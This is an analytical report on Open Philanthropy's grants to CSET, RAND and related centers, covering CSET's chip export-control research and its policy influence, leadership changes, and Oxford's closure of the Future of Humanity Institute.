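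These goals have no numbers or dates. For CHAI, Open Philanthropy had published a two-year forecast about spending and reputation. It published no comparable forecast for CSET, though it may have made one privately. Influence on policy is harder to measure than a budget, but Open Philanthropy could have predicted, for instance, how many of CSET's staff would be working in government by 2024.

### What Open Philanthropy thought could go wrong

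The first reservation Open Philanthropy published was that the grant might be premature, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. The demand in Washington did not resolve this concern, since officials can want advice that nobody is yet able to give. Toner gave a better answer. She said much of CSET's value would come from ordinary work that busy officials had no time for, such as studying how researchers move between countries and which visa rules affect them. CSET could do that work well without knowing how advanced AI would turn out. But the more CSET relied on it, the less directly it would address the accidents and arms races that had motivated the donor.

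Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security issue, which might lead to heavy regulation too early, but it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Toner thought that parts of the government would act on AI anyway, and that CSET could help make those actions more sensible. This argument is persuasive where officials have already decided to act, but less so where they might get the idea from a new center's reports.

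Although Open Philanthropy feared a catastrophe from AI, in 2019 it was more worried that the government would regulate too much too soon than that it would do too little. This concern follows from Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies would help, and it shows that Open Philanthropy did not fund CSET to lobby for strict rules on AI.

Open Philanthropy's last specific reservation was that Matheny might leave. It considered leadership even more important than usual at a new organization, and if he did leave, it expected to reconsider both its support for the center and its "alignment with" the center's plans. The university could appoint another director, but Open Philanthropy had checked only Matheny's references. He left in 2021, with about three years of the founding grant remaining.

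## What CSET studied and what it influenced, 2019 to 2026

CSET says that by 2021, the year Matheny left, it had published more than 120 reports, roughly one a week, and employed more than 50 people full time. Dewey Murdick, by then its director, said its funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables".

CSET's researchers typically combined large datasets with sources that few American officials could read, and wrote up the results briefly. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner says the team has combined data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise from the beginning. CSET also translates Chinese documents into English, and its *2022 Year in Review* reports that a government commission on China cited some of these translations in its annual report to Congress.

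### Chips and the machines that make them

CSET's best-known research is about AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI systems. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published a long technical report on them, and Khan condensed it into a brief with two pages of text, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020).

Khan estimated in the brief that chips made with the latest technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old technology. Specializing the design for AI improved cost-effectiveness by another 10 to 1,000 times for training, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. A training run that cost $5 million on the best chips would cost at least $500 million on old general-purpose ones. Only 8.5 percent of the world's chip factory capacity could make the best chips, and companies from the United States, Taiwan and South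 Korea controlled essentially all of it.

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Khan and Carrick Flynn, explained how to preserve that advantage with export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China had about 2 percent. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Khan and Flynn wanted the three governments to act together to deny China this equipment.

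Khan and Flynn argued that democracies should still sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, because otherwise Chinese customers would turn to Chinese factories. As long as China depended on imports, the exporting countries could refuse to supply particular buyers, such as the military and surveillance agencies. Khan and Flynn calculated that the equipment controls could reduce China's share of world capacity from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.2 percent after adjusting for quality. They assumed complete success, with China eventually losing all its more advanced factories.

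In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned the plan into a decision tree. He recommended that the United States and its allies first control the equipment, materials and software that China needed for advanced factories. If that failed, they could restrict the software and intellectual property that Chinese companies used to design chips. He also described ways to keep chips from dangerous users, including controls on chips that foreign factories made with American tools and on large purchases of cloud computing. But he advised governments to permit most commercial chip sales and to avoid acting alone when China could buy from another supplier.

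### Chinese military contracts

Five years later, CSET used a similar approach to study which organizations sell AI to the Chinese military. China's government encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces, a policy it calls military-civil fusion, but outsiders had little data on whether they did. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the military published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used more language models to extract details such as the winner and price, and checked a sample by hand.

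The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, using company websites and business registrations. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies opened after 2010. Some civilian universities without well-known military links also won contracts for work with clear military uses.

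This is good evidence that the military buys from a wide range of suppliers, but much weaker evidence of how capable China's military AI is. The dataset leaves out classified contracts and is missing a set of notices from early 2023. The 2,090 contracts with a published price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposedly private companies almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. They also made a small arithmetical error, reporting that the number of notices rose 16 percent from May–December 2023 to the same months of 2024, when the increase was 20 percent by their own figures (1,039 and 1,249).

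Most of the newer suppliers were not under American sanctions. McFaul and colleagues recommended a selective approach rather than many more sanctions, because blanket limits on working with Chinese universities could damage American science. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Bresnick as complaining of "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

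CSET says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* drew on CSET's research to argue against loosening the chip controls. In 2026, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul followed up with *China's Military AI Wish List*, which examined thousands of the Chinese military's requests for proposals. These requests show what the military wants to buy as well as who sells to it.

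### Automating AI research

In July 2025 CSET held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on a question closer to Open Philanthropy's original worries: what might happen as AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Khan, one of the organizers, worked at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, by the time of the report.

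The participants agreed that AI companies were already using their own models this way. An employee of one company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. They disagreed about what would come next, and the report describes four possibilities:

- AI makes research faster, which produces better AI, which makes research faster still, until progress explodes.
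- The same cycle begins but fizzles out, because each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the next.
- AI automates part of the work, but the remaining human tasks limit the overall speed. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very quickly.

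Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress will see a basic limit on its intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress will blame the software around it. They still wanted better data, such as how large a task companies delegate to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They listed ways to get it, including voluntary or mandatory disclosure and whistleblower protections, but the workshop did not produce strong recommendations.

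CSET was early to study automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said that companies were close to fully automating AI research, and asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. The report makes 23 policy recommendations in response. Khan worked on both reports, which links them directly, but this doesn't show that the workshop led to the employees' letter or affected any government decision.

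### The October 2022 export controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on selling chips and chipmaking technology to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls them a landmark in relations between the two countries. The limits stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that they also restricted the software and machines China would need to make its own chips, and the components it would need to build those machines.

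The strongest claim about CSET's influence comes from Jacobin, a socialist magazine that strongly opposed the policy. Its 2024 article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* asserts that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. It argues that people from CSET had publicly called for such controls and then held White House jobs where they could shape them.

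People from CSET did move into government, as Jacobin describes. Matheny had urged Congress in September 2020 to control chipmaking equipment together with allies, and Khan testified to the Senate in favor of chip controls in March 2021. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) reports that Khan became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council the next month. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) reports that Matheny went to the White House in 2021 and held three posts there at once, including coordinator for technology at the council. Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written a CSET report on working with allies, also became a national security official, and Ben Buchanan of the founding team got a White House job.

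The timing also fits, since The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden's staff spent the first two years of his presidency preparing the controls and that he had approved them by early 2022. Jacobin also names Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, but he joined CSET only in February 2022, so his work there probably came too late to influence the basic decision.

The content of the rule fits Jacobin's account less well:

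| | Khan and Flynn's proposals, 2020 and 2021 | The October 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny China the advanced machines | Restricted the advanced machines |
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling them for peaceful commercial use | Blocked sales of high-end AI chips to China |
| Allies | Act together with the other main suppliers | The United States acted first, without them |
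| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported chips | Keep as large a lead as possible |

The last row reflects a policy change that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced in September 2022. According to CNAS (2023), the United States had previously wanted to stay only a couple of generations ahead. CNAS objected to the controls because it thought it would be better to keep China dependent on American technology, an argument that Khan and Flynn had made in a 2020 CSET publication.

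CSET had also warned about unilateral export controls. In May 2022 it proposed a new system of controls with other countries, and in July it described how earlier unilateral restrictions had harmed the American satellite industry. CSET says only that it "actively contributed" to that year's discussions of export controls and that the satellite study became part of the debate after October. This modest account is fairly credible because think tanks have an incentive to take credit for landmark policies, although CSET may also have wanted to avoid looking responsible for a contested government rule.

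Khan and Matheny may still have influenced the rule, since officials can change their minds or accept a policy stricter than the one they proposed. Khan had spent years mapping the supply chain that the rule was meant to disrupt, so his work probably made some difference. But the White House may have hired people who understood chips because it already wanted to restrict them. In that case, CSET gave the government better-prepared staff but not the idea for the restrictions.

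The idea also had other sources. By April 2020 the Dutch government had declined to renew a license for ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and Khan and Flynn praised that decision as a start. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra traces the break with China to the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, which he says gave China good reason not to rely on American technology. Schmidt's national commission, on which Matheny served, had also recommended staying at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies also spread the idea of a race with China.

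Officials explain the controls by the importance of AI. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, cites the military and economic benefits of being as far ahead in AI as possible. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, thought the policy showed foresight because it came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside AI laboratories believed that more computing power would keep producing better systems. Khan had told policymakers more than two years earlier that computing power was limiting progress in AI. This is probably CSET's best claim to have contributed to the chip ban, even though Khan drew a different conclusion from it.

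On this evidence, CSET probably made the controls better informed, especially those on equipment, and may have helped them arrive sooner. Nobody has shown that the United States would have left chip exports unrestricted without CSET.

The dispute over chip sales continued in December 2025, when President Trump approved licenses for some advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). The approval brought policy somewhat closer to what Khan and Flynn recommended in 2020, but it hardly carried out their plan, which depended on close cooperation with allies and strict limits on who could buy.

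### Testimony, citations and government jobs

CSET's smaller claims of influence are easier to check. In 2022 it published a report about inconsistent federal, state and local rules for buying communications technology, and the Federal Communications Commission cited the report when it banned new sales of some systems. The citation shows that someone at the agency used the report, though the agency might have made the same decision without it. CSET also points out that the Biden administration made it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to stay in the country, as CSET had recommended in 2019 and 2020. This is weaker evidence, because many universities and technology companies wanted the same changes.

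By 2021 the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and think tanks ranging from Brookings to the conservative American Enterprise Institute had cited CSET's research. This suggests that people across the political spectrum trusted it. The national commission on AI cited it too, but Matheny was a member of that commission.

CSET's staff testify often. In 2022 they appeared before the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, two House committees and the US-China commission. In 2025 Toner testified to a House subcommittee about protecting trade secrets in AI, and Hannas told a Senate committee about China's methods of acquiring foreign technology. Legislators invite experts they think will be useful or will support what they already believe, so these appearances are better evidence of demand for CSET's work than of its effects.

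One of CSET's three founding goals was to prepare people for government, and it has clearly had some success. By 2021, former staff worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. In 2022, four researchers began one-year fellowships at agencies such as the State, Defense and Commerce departments. But some of CSET's recruits had come from government, and it can't take much credit when they return.

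Before the controls, Muehlhauser included Khan's 2020 work in a list of research that he suspected had made good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. He added that each item had presumably helped only a very small amount, and that in most cases it was still possible that the effect had been harmful. Muehlhauser had investigated the CSET grant for the donor, so his judgment was not independent. Jacobin is independent of the donor, but it also has a reason to exaggerate CSET's power, because an influential think tank makes a better target for criticism.

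### Winning the competition

In 2025, CSET held its first spring symposium, titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The main speaker was Alan Estevez, who had led the part of the Commerce Department that issued the October 2022 controls. Later that year he joined CSET's new advisory board. Yet Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared that officials were too focused on technological superiority.

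CSET's annual report for 2025 shows a similar emphasis to the symposium. It describes the work of seven research teams, and all the descriptions except those of the biotechnology and workforce teams mention China, Chinese companies or Chinese hackers. None of the seven mentions AI accidents or a loss of control over AI, although the governance team studied how AI causes harm. This count is crude because it treats a passing reference to China the same as a team devoted to China. It also leaves out the workshop on automated research, which Toner describes separately in her introduction.

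One explanation is that CSET was answering policymakers' questions, as its founders had promised, and many of those questions in Washington are about China. Officials might also ignore a center that only told them to worry less about winning. CSET's research was often more cautious than the symposium's title. In 2020, Khan and Flynn told officials that China had only 1.1 percent of the world's capacity for near-state-of-the-art chips, adjusted for quality, which was a reason not to panic. CSET's Andrew Lohn argued in a September 2026 report that winning the AI race "does not guarantee any economic, social, or military benefit", according to CSET's *CyberAI*.

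On this view, the difference between Open Philanthropy's fears and CSET's agenda is a sign that CSET is independent of its donor. Open Philanthropy probably would not have chosen that title for a symposium. But CSET still depends on officials to read its reports, invite its experts and hire its staff.

The less favorable explanation is that Open Philanthropy's money intensified the rivalry it feared. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how early concern about AI misuse in general turned into a focus on China. CSET contributed to that change, though not alone, by giving Washington both detailed research on Chinese technology and people who could use that research. Several of those people were in the White House when Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible, a goal close to the pursuit of superiority that Danzig had warned about.

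Some people who worry about advanced AI would deny that chip controls make it more dangerous. Danzig feared the spread of complicated military systems to more countries, and chip controls may slow that spread. Toner and colleagues note that limits on computing power could let the United States and its allies slow competitors' large-scale automation of AI research. A country with a secure lead might also feel able to delay a risky system for more testing. If so, a donor worried about accidents could reasonably welcome the October 2022 controls, even if officials adopted them mainly for the sake of superiority.

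That argument depends on how the leading country uses its lead. If its companies spend the extra time building more powerful systems instead of testing the ones they have, the controls do little for safety. The controls may also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. CNAS (2023) thought China could not recover in the short term but that the American advantage would be vulnerable over time, especially if other countries did not adopt similar controls. Danzig also wanted the United States to help its opponents prevent accidents, and a policy meant to hold China back probably makes such cooperation harder. The controls could easily have reduced one risk and increased another, so it is unclear whether CSET's contribution to them served its donor's purpose.

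Toner wrote that in 2026 CSET would put more effort into studying American and Chinese technology, continue its work on how the United States can responsibly use AI for national security, and invest in a new project to extract information from scientific papers. It would also expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) records her comments in TIME that August on the race to automate AI research. The expansion brings CSET closer to Open Philanthropy's original concerns, but it is weak evidence of the donor's influence, because by 2026 employees of AI companies were raising the same concerns.

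## What happened when founding directors left, 2021 to 2026

Matheny had run CSET for about two years when he left for the White House in spring 2021. Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Joel Hellman, the dean, credited Matheny in a note to staff with making the center "a major player" in its field, according to a press report that CSET republished. Dewey Murdick became interim director.

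### Why the donor gave more

That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years. The founding grant had more than two years left to run, so Open Philanthropy could have waited to see how CSET did under a new director.

Open Philanthropy published almost no reasons for the grant. In its short record of the grant, it wrote that the money was meant to add to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI, and it mentioned neither Matheny's departure nor Murdick.

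CSET called the grant a "vote of confidence" in its work and its policy outcomes. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that this one was "validation funding". Tessa Baker, the director of operations, said CSET could expand the grant because the donor trusted it to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement. The explanation is plausible because CSET had grown quickly and government reports were citing its research, although any center would describe a large new grant as a reward for good work.

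The grant can't have been based much on Murdick's record as director, since he had been in charge for only a few months. Open Philanthropy was mostly judging the organization Matheny had left behind, but it also knew something about the people who remained. Murdick, Toner and Baker all belonged to the founding team that Open Philanthropy had called "impressive" in 2019, when it listed Murdick's earlier jobs at the Department of Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization.

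Matheny's departure for the White House probably helped, since CSET was meant to prepare people for such jobs. A donor might react differently if a founder left after a quarrel or went to work for a company the center studied.

Open Philanthropy had promised only to reconsider, and it may have done so carefully in private. Still, its decision suggests that a founder can be essential at the start and replaceable two years later. Matheny's reputation had helped CSET get its money, its host and its first staff, and CSET kept most of these when he left. The change was easier because CSET still had plenty of money, whereas a center whose founder leaves six months before the grant runs out has to find a director and a donor at the same time.

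### The donor follows Matheny to RAND

Matheny stayed at the White House for little more than a year. In June 2022, RAND, which the Ford Foundation had backed in 1948, announced that he would become its president and chief executive in July (RAND, 2022). RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) lists preventing "technological disaster" among his first priorities.

Government agencies and other clients pay for most of RAND's research. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, it relies on philanthropy to study questions that may be too big, complex or new for those clients. A gift that the president can spend freely is therefore worth more to him than a contract of the same size, because it lets him start research no client has ordered.

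In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny used the money to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. A separate gift of $14 million, which Open Philanthropy lists without a date, was also his to direct, and he assigned it to biosecurity.

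More gifts followed on the same terms. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023, and its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* adds $2.5 million for the training program and the research fund. Matheny allocated all of a later $6 million gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million, which he divided among uses including RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes one more gift of $5 million, bringing the total for the seven gifts to $46 million.

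This is close to what Karnofsky had recommended, but Matheny probably had less discretion than it sounds. The donor's biosecurity program recommended the biosecurity gift, and Matheny spent it on biosecurity. He knew each program's priorities and presumably wanted the next gift too.

The repeated gifts are also weaker evidence of Matheny's ability than they may seem, because they largely reflect one person's favorable judgment. Muehlhauser, who had also investigated the CSET grants and had followed Matheny's work closely, recommended at least three of the seven.

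Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's ties with RAND, but the funder did not take money away from CSET to follow the center's founder there. Its budget was large enough to support both, so its funding does not show whether it valued the founder or the center more.

### What RAND built

On October 1, 2025, RAND merged two of its newer centers, both working on subjects that Open Philanthropy cared about, into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The Technology and Security Policy Center had studied AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the Meselson Center had studied biological threats. The records show that Open Philanthropy funded the Technology and Security Policy Center directly, but not how much of the biosecurity gift went to the Meselson Center.

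CAST's director, Sella Nevo, previously led a team at Google that used machine learning for humanitarian work such as flood forecasting. The center's subjects include the security of AI systems, the computing power they need, and "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all other life. RAND says that donors support much of CAST's research and that the research is "independently initiated", unlike most of RAND's work for clients.

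CAST runs a project called Canary with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to assess the risks of the most advanced models. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a RAND interview from July 2026, Nevo said that models could do very little when these evaluations began three years earlier. By 2026 they could work with cloud labs, automated laboratories that take orders remotely, to design and make potentially concerning products with no human involved. Nevo said they were getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own. CAST had also told the US government and leading AI companies how to build data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

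Before the merger, RAND researchers worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on an index of AI tools for biology. They evaluated more than 1,100 publicly available tools, analyzed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source.

In an interview on RAND's own website, Nevo called CAST "pivotal" to US policy in recent years. The interview includes no example of a government decision that CAST changed. It does include a more specific claim, that many leading AI laboratories now use a security standard for model weights (the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned) based on Nevo's work. This claim is more useful because outsiders can check it against the companies' published security policies.

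Matheny was still RAND's president in May 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him on a senior appointment. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) places CAST in a division that also includes the China Research Center and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. RAND School of Public Policy's *Public Policy Graduate Programs* lists a master's degree in technology policy, but the school has existed since 1970 and Open Philanthropy's gifts may not have paid for the degree.

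Matheny had advantages at RAND that he had lacked at CSET, because RAND already had hundreds of funders, a long relationship with the military and a graduate school. CAST's growth is therefore weaker evidence of his ability to start an institution from nothing than CSET's was, but it suggests that a donor can get a new center by backing someone who runs an established institution.

### Murdick leaves and Toner takes over

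Murdick led CSET until September 2, 2025, when Toner became interim executive director. CSET's announcement praised his leadership but gave no reason for his departure (CSET, 2025). Toner had been director of strategy and foundational research grants, and had run a program that gave out several million dollars for technical research. CSET had itself become a small donor, funding work such as a Stanford laboratory's study of how to measure the reliability of machine learning systems.

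Toner was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. By August, CSET's staff page listed her as executive director. She is the third person to lead the center in seven years. All three came from the founding team, which has given CSET a good deal of continuity and has also put a former employee of its founding donor in charge.

Toner used the change of leadership to review CSET's strategy. The four priorities the center announced as a result all build on work it was already doing, but its new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, came from outside. HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role* reports that she had directed strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy and had earlier co-founded a Johns Hopkins institute on making autonomous systems trustworthy.

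In October 2025 CSET also set up its first advisory board, with six members. Four of them, including Estevez, had held senior federal posts. According to CSET, Joel Meyer works on Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies, and Michael Brown is a partner at an investment firm and advises Schmidt's SCSP. Another member, Michael Howard, helps run Maryland's public pension fund. None of the six biographies mentions Open Philanthropy.

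CSET's board can introduce a new director to officials and possible donors, but it presumably can't dismiss her, because CSET belongs to Georgetown. Ed Scott sat on the Center for Global Development's governing board, so he could have helped choose Nancy Birdsall's successor. CSET's donor, by contrast, influences a succession mainly through its decision about the next grant.

### CHAI under Russell

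CHAI has not faced this test. Russell still leads it after ten years, and CHAI does not appear to have published a succession plan.

A change of director would probably matter less to CHAI's researchers than it did to CSET's. CHAI's professors have university posts that do not depend on the center, so they could keep supervising students and publishing if Russell stepped down.

The center itself might suffer more. Someone would have to raise money for the staff and the annual workshop, and a successor would not automatically have Russell's access to governments or his standing in the field. There are surely more candidates now than in 2016, partly because CHAI trained some of them, but a young professor who is good at AI safety research may not want to spend years running a center.

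Most of CSET's staff, by contrast, depended on the center for their jobs, so it needed a new director immediately. But it had managers who already ran large parts of it, and Georgetown could promote one of them.

### Backing scientists and backing founders

The quantitative evidence for backing people over long periods is better in science than in think tanks. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, with a group that relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder. The Howard Hughes institute appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly tolerant of early failure. The National Institutes of Health typically paid for a specified project and reviewed it sooner.

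The institute picks scientists who are already doing very well, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of a Howard Hughes appointment, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. They also compared changes over time. If one group went from five papers a year to eight and the other from five to six, they would credit the program with two extra papers a year, not three.

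They estimated that the program increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Supporters of hits-based giving would predict roughly this pattern, since people with more freedom produce more failures and more major successes.

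The weighting can correct only for differences that show up in a scientist's record, and the institute's reviewers may have noticed promise that papers and prizes don't capture. Howard Hughes investigators also received generous funding, so the study can't fully separate the effects of patience and money.

The result applies better to Russell than to Matheny because Russell was an established scientist who received five years of support for a line of research he had already begun. But Open Philanthropy was also paying him to build a center, and his papers gave little indication of how well he would do that.

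Someone about to found an institution has often never founded one, whereas a scientist's past papers are a reasonable guide to future ones because the work is much the same. Matheny had run IARPA, but that agency already had staff, a budget and a place in government when he took over. Besides being right about the subject, a founder has to hire people, persuade donors and organize other people's work.

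A funder that appoints dozens of scientists can also expect some mistakes to cancel out, and can compare the people it chose with hundreds of similar people it didn't. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, made one very large grant to one new think tank, and nobody can observe what another director would have done with the money.

When a great scientist retires, the laboratory may close without anyone considering the grants a failure, but a founder who wants an institution to last has to make it work without the founder. By that standard, Matheny's best result was a founding team that included two people who could run CSET after he left.

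## University centers and freestanding institutes, 2020 to 2026

CSET's two changes of director were easier because Georgetown employed its staff and held its money throughout. A host university can also greatly harm a center. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had done much to make existential risk an academic subject. In 2020 the university's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, and the university closed it in April 2024.

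A university gives a new research group a reputation, researchers and protections that would take it years to acquire alone. Georgetown's name reassured CSET's first recruits, and Berkeley supplied CHAI with doctoral students and with professors who already had salaries. Tenured professors are hard to dismiss, so they can publish findings that donors or politicians dislike. A university may also protect people from looking foolish. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), reprints a poem in which the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote that its members' unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule" at Oxford.

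In return, the university charges indirect costs and decides whom the center may hire, how much it may pay them and whether it may accept a gift. These rules protect the university from bad contracts and embarrassing donors. They work much better for a department that replaces a retiring professor every few years than for a center that has just received a large grant.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

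FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom had heard that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Oxford also seated the two men together at a dinner for donors. A small part of the gift funded the institute for three years. Martin had chosen the general subject and Bostrom had the specific idea, so FHI is another case initiated partly by the funder and partly by the researcher.

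FHI was short of money for its first decade. Between 2005 and 2016 it received a little over £4 million from Martin's school at Oxford, the insurance company Amlin and private donors, about 60 percent of it from the school. In the early years it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They worked on the ethics of human enhancement partly because the European Union would pay for it. FHI later studied risk models in the insurance industry for Amlin.

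Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, brought in much more money. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what those earlier donors had given in a decade, and Sandberg says the donation behind it was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI grew to around 40 people and could choose its own subjects. But it left much of the grant unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring.

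Hiring had been difficult even before the freeze. Members of the faculty sat on FHI's appointment panels, and recruits had to fit into Oxford's pay structure. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. Because the university made it hard to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of them. These short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but they left most of the staff without a professor's job security.

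Small tasks took a lot of work too. After both the donor and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's administrators jokingly called that amount of work "the Oxford". During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay to expand FHI's COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

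The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, with occasional exceptions. Researchers left, and FHI could not replace most of them. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on April 16, 2024. Short contracts made FHI easy to close, since the faculty did not have to dismiss anyone.

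### Why Oxford closed it

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in a farewell statement, and Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", which does not explain why it closed FHI. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

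Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that Open Philanthropy also funded, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment for it. But several insiders blamed FHI itself, and their criticism is more credible because they were criticizing their own institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the first executive director of Cambridge's CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits in his report that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

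Some offenses were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, and FHI forgot to cancel a phone card it had bought for a visitor, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. The more serious problem was that the two organizations valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

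During the freeze, the same faculty took on an institute funded by another donor, Stephen Schwarzman. The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in February 2021 with a team of philosophers. So the faculty did not object to donor-funded centers in general, or to AI as a subject. Schwarzman's gift was much larger and may have paid for enough administrators to run the institute, but a philosophy faculty also knew how to judge the institute's staff.

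FHI's director, Bostrom, published an apology in January 2023 for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, having learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation, which ended that August and found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. For about seven months he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. The episode surely did not help FHI find a new home. But the freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email can't explain it, and the university told Bostrom that the email played no part in the closure.

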